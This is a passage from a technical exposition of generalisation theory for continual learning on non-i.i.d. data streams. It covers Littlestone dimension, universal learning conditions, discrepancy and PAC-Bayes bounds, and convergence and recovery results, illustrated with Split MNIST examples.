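In a sticky stream, the average loss has the right expected value but can converge very slowly. With p = 0.01, 10,000 labels give about as much information on class shares as 50 independent ones, which is far too few for the bound above. In Split MNIST, the expected value is wrong. After task 2, R̂ approximates the error rate on the digits 0 to 3. A classifier that recognises those four perfectly and never predicts any other digit has a training error of 0 but an error of 60% on all ten digits, however many images of the four are added.

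### Candidates that can be learned from any stream

Part of the argument still holds without i.i.d. data. Let Rₜ(f) be the expected loss of f on item t, given all earlier items. The difference between the actual loss and Rₜ(f) is zero on average, whatever came before, so these differences tend to cancel over a long stream. For one fixed classifier, the average loss is then close to the average of Rₜ(f). Guaranteeing this for all candidate classifiers at once requires more than a finite VC dimension.

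A threshold classifier outputs 1 if a number x exceeds a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The class of threshold classifiers has VC dimension 1, because no threshold gives 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger. These classifiers are easy to learn from i.i.d. data, but an opponent who chooses the stream can make the learner wrong every time. Suppose the opponent starts with x = 1/2. If the learner predicts 1, the opponent gives the label 0, so θ must be at least 1/2, and the next input is 3/4. If the learner then predicts 0, the label is 1, and the next input is 5/8. Each round halves the range of possible thresholds but never empties it, so after 20 rounds the learner has made 20 mistakes even though some threshold fits all 20 labels.

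The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of rounds in which an opponent can force a mistake every time while some candidate still fits all the labels. It is infinite for thresholds on the real numbers. If a computer stores x in 32 bits, the dimension is 32, because the opponent runs out of new thresholds after 32 rounds.

Dawid and Tewari (2022), in *On Learnability under General Stochastic Processes*, apply this to random streams with any kind of dependence or drift. Their learner receives all n items and then chooses one classifier f̂. Its score is

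(1/n) Σₜ Rₜ(f̂),

and they compare this with the best score of any candidate. They prove that the worst-case gap shrinks to zero exactly when the Littlestone dimension d is finite, which is also the condition for vanishing regret per round. If d is infinite, the worst-case gap is at least 1/8 however long the stream is. If d is finite, choosing the candidate with the lowest training error is enough, and the gap shrinks at a rate of √(d/n). With d = 32 and 10,000 items, this is about 0.06 if the unknown constant is 1.

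Unlike regret, this score reflects forgetting, because it measures the final classifier's performance on the distributions from the whole stream. The method that achieves it minimises the error over all past items, so the learner must have kept them or an adequate summary. The score excludes distributions that haven't occurred yet, so after task 2 of Split MNIST it covers new images of 0s but not of 4s.

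Dawid and Tewari show when the result extends to a fixed target distribution P*. Let P̄ₙ be the average of the n distributions along the stream. For losses between 0 and 1, the expected excess loss on P* is at most

2·E[distance between P̄ₙ and P*] + the expected gap above,

where the distance is total variation. With all ten digits as the target, the distance is 0.6 after task 2 of Split MNIST, so the bound exceeds 1 and is useless. After task 4 the distance is 0.2 and the bound is 0.4 plus the gap. It reaches the gap alone only after task 5, when the cumulative mix matches the target.

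### Streams on which any rule can be learned

*Learning Whenever Learning is Possible* (Hanneke, 2017) restricts the stream instead of the candidate rules. Each item x has the label f*(x), without noise, where f* is a fixed, unknown rule. The learner trains on the first n items and is scored by its long-run average loss on all later items. Learning is universal if, for every f*, this loss tends to zero as n grows.

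Let μ̂(A) be the long-run share of the stream's inputs that fall in a region A. (If the share never settles, μ̂(A) is the highest value that it keeps returning to.) Universal learning is possible exactly when, for every sequence of regions A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ … that have no point common to all of them,

lim E[μ̂(Aₖ)] = 0 as k → ∞.

The condition requires a region's share of the stream to approach zero as the region shrinks to nothing. The stream 1, 2, 3, … violates this. Let Aₖ contain all whole numbers from k upwards. No number belongs to every Aₖ, but each Aₖ contains all but the first k − 1 items, so its long-run share is always 1.

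An equivalent version is easier to apply. Divide the inputs into any countable collection of cells. With probability 1,

μ̂(all cells without an item among the first n) → 0 as n → ∞.

This resembles a missing mass that has to vanish, measured on the actual future of the stream rather than under a fixed class distribution.

All i.i.d. and stationary streams satisfy the condition, including the sticky stream if its first class is drawn from the long-run mix. The class frequencies don't have to converge. Hanneke gives an example of a stream that alternates between two inputs in blocks, each three times as long as the last. The share of either input keeps swinging between about a quarter and three quarters, but a learner makes no more mistakes once it has received both labels.

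Some standard methods fail on streams that meet the condition. In one of Hanneke's examples, the inputs lie between 0 and 1. During each period, one half of this range is busy and receives random inputs with label 1, while the quiet half receives occasional inputs with label 0 at evenly spaced points. The halves then swap roles for a much longer period. By the end of a period, the evenly spaced points in the quiet half greatly outnumber the random inputs it received in earlier periods. A nearest-neighbour classifier trained up to that moment predicts 0 almost everywhere in that half. Whenever that half is busy again, the classifier misclassifies nearly every input, so its running error rate keeps returning to nearly 100%.

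When inputs can be any real numbers, no single method with a fixed final classifier succeeds on every stream that meets the condition. Hanneke constructs a method that succeeds on all of them by continuing to adapt to later inputs, without their labels. Adapting doesn't enlarge the set of learnable streams, but it removes the need to design a different method for each one.

If the learner also receives each label after its prediction, it can learn on more streams. The condition is then that, for every division into cells, the number of different cells among the first n items grows more slowly than n:

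(number of cells visited)/n → 0.

Hanneke proved that such a condition is necessary but left open whether it is sufficient, and whether one online method could succeed on every learnable stream. Moïse Blanchard answered yes to both questions in 2022, using a variant of the nearest-neighbour rule.

### A stream that never stops bringing new classes

Hanneke's conditions allow new classes to keep appearing forever, but only if old classes take up nearly all of the later stream. If each class consists of a single image, the calculation stays exact and the cells can be the classes themselves.

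| Stream | Share of later items from unseen classes | Different classes among n items | Learnable by a fixed classifier | Learnable online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each class arrives in one block of 500 items and never returns | 1 | n/500 | No | No |
| The same, but the k-th class has k items | 1 | about √(2n) | No | Yes |
| Independent draws, with probability 1/(k(k + 1)) for class k | about 0.9/√n | about 1.8√n | Yes | Yes |

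In the first stream, a fixed classifier eventually gets everything wrong because every later class is new. An online learner that copies the last label is wrong only 0.2% of the time, but this error rate never falls to zero, so the stream fails the strict test of universal learning. The longer blocks in the second stream solve this problem for the online learner but do not help the fixed classifier.

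The third stream also produces new classes forever. After 10,000 items, about 180 classes have appeared, and unseen classes make up about 0.9% of the distribution. After a million items, about 1,800 have appeared, and the unseen share is about 0.09%. Stickiness would slow this decline, but the share would still go to zero.

Real classes contain many different images, and the conditions must also hold for finer divisions of each class, because universal learning includes rules whose labels vary arbitrarily within a class. This changes the second row. If classes never return and their images vary continuously, one can divide each class into so many cells that nearly every item is the first in its cell, so the stream fails even the online condition. A pretrained network that already groups the images of a class faces a much easier problem.

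A finite part of a stream isn't enough to determine which row the stream belongs to. Hanneke proves that, when there are infinitely many possible inputs, no statistical test can reliably determine whether a stream permits universal learning by any of the three kinds of learner, even as the amount of data grows without limit. The theory also gives no error rates, so an engineer can't use it to predict how small the loss will be after a given number of items.

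### Comparing the buffer with the target

Ye and Bors, in *Task-Free Continual Learning via Online Discrepancy Distance Learning*, give a bound for a finite stream and a limited buffer. They measure how well the buffer represents a target distribution by the discrepancy distance,

disc(P, M) = max |P(h and h′ disagree) − M(h and h′ disagree)|,

where M is the distribution of the buffer's contents and the maximum is over all pairs of candidate classifiers h and h′. (This is the version for ordinary errors.) Suppose the buffer holds equal numbers of the digits 1, 2 and 3 after task 2 of Split MNIST but has lost every 0. Two classifiers that disagree only on 0s disagree on a quarter of the cumulative mix and on nothing in the buffer, so the discrepancy is 1/4.

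The bound follows from the triangle inequality. Let h_M be the best candidate for the buffer and h_P the best for the target. If h is wrong on an item, then h disagrees with h_M, or h_M disagrees with h_P, or h_P is wrong. Replacing the first disagreement rate by its value on the buffer costs at most the discrepancy, so

error of h on P ≤ disagreement of h and h_M on M + disc(P, M) + η,

where η is the disagreement rate of h_M and h_P on the target plus the error rate of h_P. The bound needs no task boundaries, and the target can be the stream so far or a separate test. Ye and Bors explain forgetting as growth in the discrepancy when a full buffer loses old data.

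A learner can estimate the discrepancy from unlabelled samples, but η depends on the true labels of the target, so a small discrepancy doesn't guarantee a small error on the target. If the labelling rule changes while the inputs stay the same, the discrepancy is zero and the whole error is in η. If the candidates are networks large enough to fit any labels on the available images, two of them can agree on every stored image and disagree on all the others. The estimated discrepancy is then close to 1, even when the buffer is a fair sample.

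The distance can also exaggerate the difficulty of a change. Peng, Tadipatri and colleagues (2026), in *Recovery Guarantees for Continual Learning of Dependent Tasks*, consider two regression tasks with the same true function, where the inputs of the second are those of the first multiplied by s. For normally distributed inputs and squared error, the distance is proportional to s² − 1. With s = 100 it is 9,999 times a constant, although a learner that found the function in task 1 would already have solved task 2. For classification the distance can't exceed 1, but a value near 1 makes the bound useless.

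Ye and Bors also analyse a system that freezes a copy of its classifier from time to time and adds a new one. The system can then classify each input with the copy whose buffer suits it best, which lowers the bound. Choosing the copy at test time is the task-prediction problem again, and wrong choices add to the error.

### A bound that scores a different model on each task

The PAC-Bayes bound of Wang and colleagues assumes that the data within each task are i.i.d. PAC-Bayes theory concerns a random classifier whose parameters come from a distribution Q, and it penalises Q for moving away from a reference distribution chosen before the data arrived. Here Qₜ is the distribution after task t, and the reference is Qₜ₋₁. With probability at least 1 − δ,

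Σₜ Rₜ(Qₜ) ≤ Σₜ R̂ₜ(Qₜ) + Σₜ λK²/mₜ + Σₜ KL(Qₜ‖Qₜ₋₁)/λ + T·log(T/δ)/λ.

In this formula, Rₜ and R̂ₜ are the expected and training loss on task t, K is the largest possible loss, and λ is a positive constant. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far Qₜ has moved. The term mₜ is the number of items the model had time to process. If a stream delivers 100 images per second and the model can train on only 50, it loses half of them.

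For example, take five tasks of 12,000 images with a largest loss of 1, a divergence of 100 per task and δ = 5%. With the best λ for these numbers, the penalty is about 0.19 per task. If the model is too slow to process more than 6,000 images per task, the penalty rises to 0.26. Wang and colleagues use this to argue that slow training methods have a hidden disadvantage.

The left side of the bound adds up the model's risk on each task, measured just after it finishes training on that task. A learner that recognised each pair of digits in Split MNIST perfectly, then forgot them during the next task, would have a total risk of zero but a final accuracy of 20% over all ten digits. The bound therefore covers new images from the current task but doesn't limit forgetting, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their sum can't represent a global expectation. A small divergence between successive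 models lowers the penalty but doesn't bound the later model's error on the earlier task.

### Convergence without i.i.d. inputs

Stronger results are possible if one set of parameters is right for every task. In *Global Convergence of Continual Learning on Non-IID Data*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) study models whose output depends on a weighted sum of the inputs, x·w, including linear regression, logistic regression and some models with cut-off outputs. In their first case, the same true parameters w* generate the labels of all tasks. The inputs can be dependent, drifting or sorted, as long as they are bounded, but the noise in each label must average zero given the past.

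Their learner stores its current parameters and the running sum of xxᵀ, the matrix G from the discussion of ridge regression. For linear regression, its update is ordinary recursive least squares, apart from a step that keeps the parameters within a fixed range. After m tasks,

‖w_m − w*‖² = O(log m / λ_min),

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of G plus the identity matrix. It measures how much evidence the inputs have given about the direction in which they varied least. If it grows faster than log m, the parameters converge to w*, and the model becomes accurate on every bounded input, including inputs from future tasks.

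In the example with features u and v, v is 0 for all of the first 1,000 items, which come from classes A and B, so the eigenvalue λ_min is still at its starting value of 1. After another 1,000 items from C and D, λ_min is 501. The learner can compute λ_min at any moment without knowing w*.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that the average loss on the data of all earlier tasks approaches the loss of w* at a rate of √(log t / t) after t tasks. This doesn't require λ_min to grow, because errors in a direction where the inputs have no component don't affect the loss on those inputs. But without that growth, the guarantee covers only the data already seen.

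The second case does not assume that the tasks share a solution, but it covers only linear regression. Each task has its own true parameters, which scatter around a common centre w*, and their expected deviation from w*, given the past, must be zero. This holds, for example, if each task is drawn independently from a fixed finite set, so that tasks keep returning. The learner then converges to w* if the inputs are varied enough.

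The centre can be a poor solution for every task. If the true weight is +1 in half of the tasks and −1 in the other half, the centre is 0, and the model converges to a state where its output no longer depends on its input. The paper's simulation used 100 tasks from three groups with clearly different parameters. Plain gradient descent moved to the parameters of the most recent group, while the new method settled near the average of the three, whether the groups came in sequence or at random. The theorem covers only the random order, because in a fixed sequence the next deviation is partly predictable. The method converges to a stable compromise, which Zhu and colleagues note has a higher loss than separate parameters for each task.

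### Recovery from stored items

Peng and colleagues also assume one true function for all tasks, but it can be nonlinear, so their results could in principle cover a deep network. They assume that the inputs of each task are transformations of earlier inputs. Rotated MNIST fits this description, since each image in task 2 is a rotated image from task 1. Split MNIST doesn't, because an image of a 0 in an earlier task doesn't determine which image of a 2 appears in a later one.

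If the learner stores nₜ items from each of T tasks and finds the best fit to all of them, with equal weight on each task, the average squared error over new inputs from those tasks is of order

1/(T · min nₜ),

ignoring logarithms and terms that depend on the noise and the model's size. Ten tasks with equal stores have a bound ten times lower than one such task alone. The extra tasks help because all of them provide evidence about the same function. The bound depends only logarithmically on how strongly the transformations stretch the inputs, so multiplying them by 100 does little harm.

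The theorem requires storing many items from each task. Each nₜ must be at least of order κ²·p·log T, where p is the number of parameters and κ² depends on the data. For a linear model with normally distributed inputs, κ² is 3. With 768 parameters and ten tasks, this requires about 5,300 stored items per task if the unknown constant is 1. With the same κ² and constant, a network with a million parameters would need about 7 million per task, but a Split MNIST task has only about 12,000 images. Peng and colleagues name the storage requirement as a limitation. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best possible fit, which nobody can generally guarantee for a deep network.

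Their bound for distillation, where the new model learns to match an older model's outputs on stored inputs, is weaker. Each task counts a quarter as much as the next one, so after ten tasks the first has about 1/262,000 of the weight of the last. A large error on the first task would barely affect the bound. Part of this weakness may come from the proof, which needs weights that shrink rapidly for earlier tasks to keep the bound from growing exponentially.

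A third theorem allows the task weights to depend on the data, for example to emphasise tasks on which the model does badly. But with ten tasks and 500 stored items per task, the largest weight can exceed the smallest by at most 0.02%, which is too little to emphasise any task meaningfully.

### Which assumptions an engineer can check

| Result | In place of fully i.i.d. data | New data covered |
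|---|---|---|
| Dawid and Tewari | A limited set of candidates and access to all past data | New items from the past distributions |
| Hanneke | Recurrence: later inputs mostly fall in cells already visited | All later items, in the limit |
| Ye and Bors | Stored data close to the target | The chosen target, apart from the unobservable η |
| Wang and colleagues | i.i.d. data within each task | The current task |
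| Zhu and colleagues, first case | A shared solution and varied inputs | All bounded inputs, in the limit |
| Zhu and colleagues, second case | Solutions scattered around a fixed centre | The centre, not the individual tasks |
| Peng and colleagues | A shared solution, related inputs and many stored items | New items from past tasks |

Assumptions about stored data are the easiest to check. An engineer can compare the number of items in the buffer with the number of parameters, and can measure the variety of the inputs by computing λ_min directly from the running sums. Comparing the buffer with all past data is harder, because the learner has discarded most of that data. The learner would need a second, independent sample of the stream, or at least class counters to compare the class shares.

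Data seen so far can show that no single function fits every task, but they can't guarantee that one will fit future tasks. If the same input has different labels in two tasks, and noise can't explain the difference, no single function fits both. If a model can fit each task's stored items separately but not together, that is weaker evidence of a conflict, because the training may have failed. Even if a model fits all the stored items perfectly, the next task may follow a different rule. Assuming that the rule stays the same is safe for digit recognition, but a change in diagnostic practice would break that assumption for medical data.

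Limits on drift have the same problem, because an engineer can estimate how far the stream has already moved but not how far it will move next. The bound for a fixed target P* also requires the engineer to specify that target.

Recurrence is the hardest to establish. An engineer can record how often old classes or tasks have returned, but Hanneke's theorem on testing shows that no general test can determine whether they will keep returning. Evidence that they will has to come from knowledge of the source, such as knowing that influenza returns to a hospital every winter.
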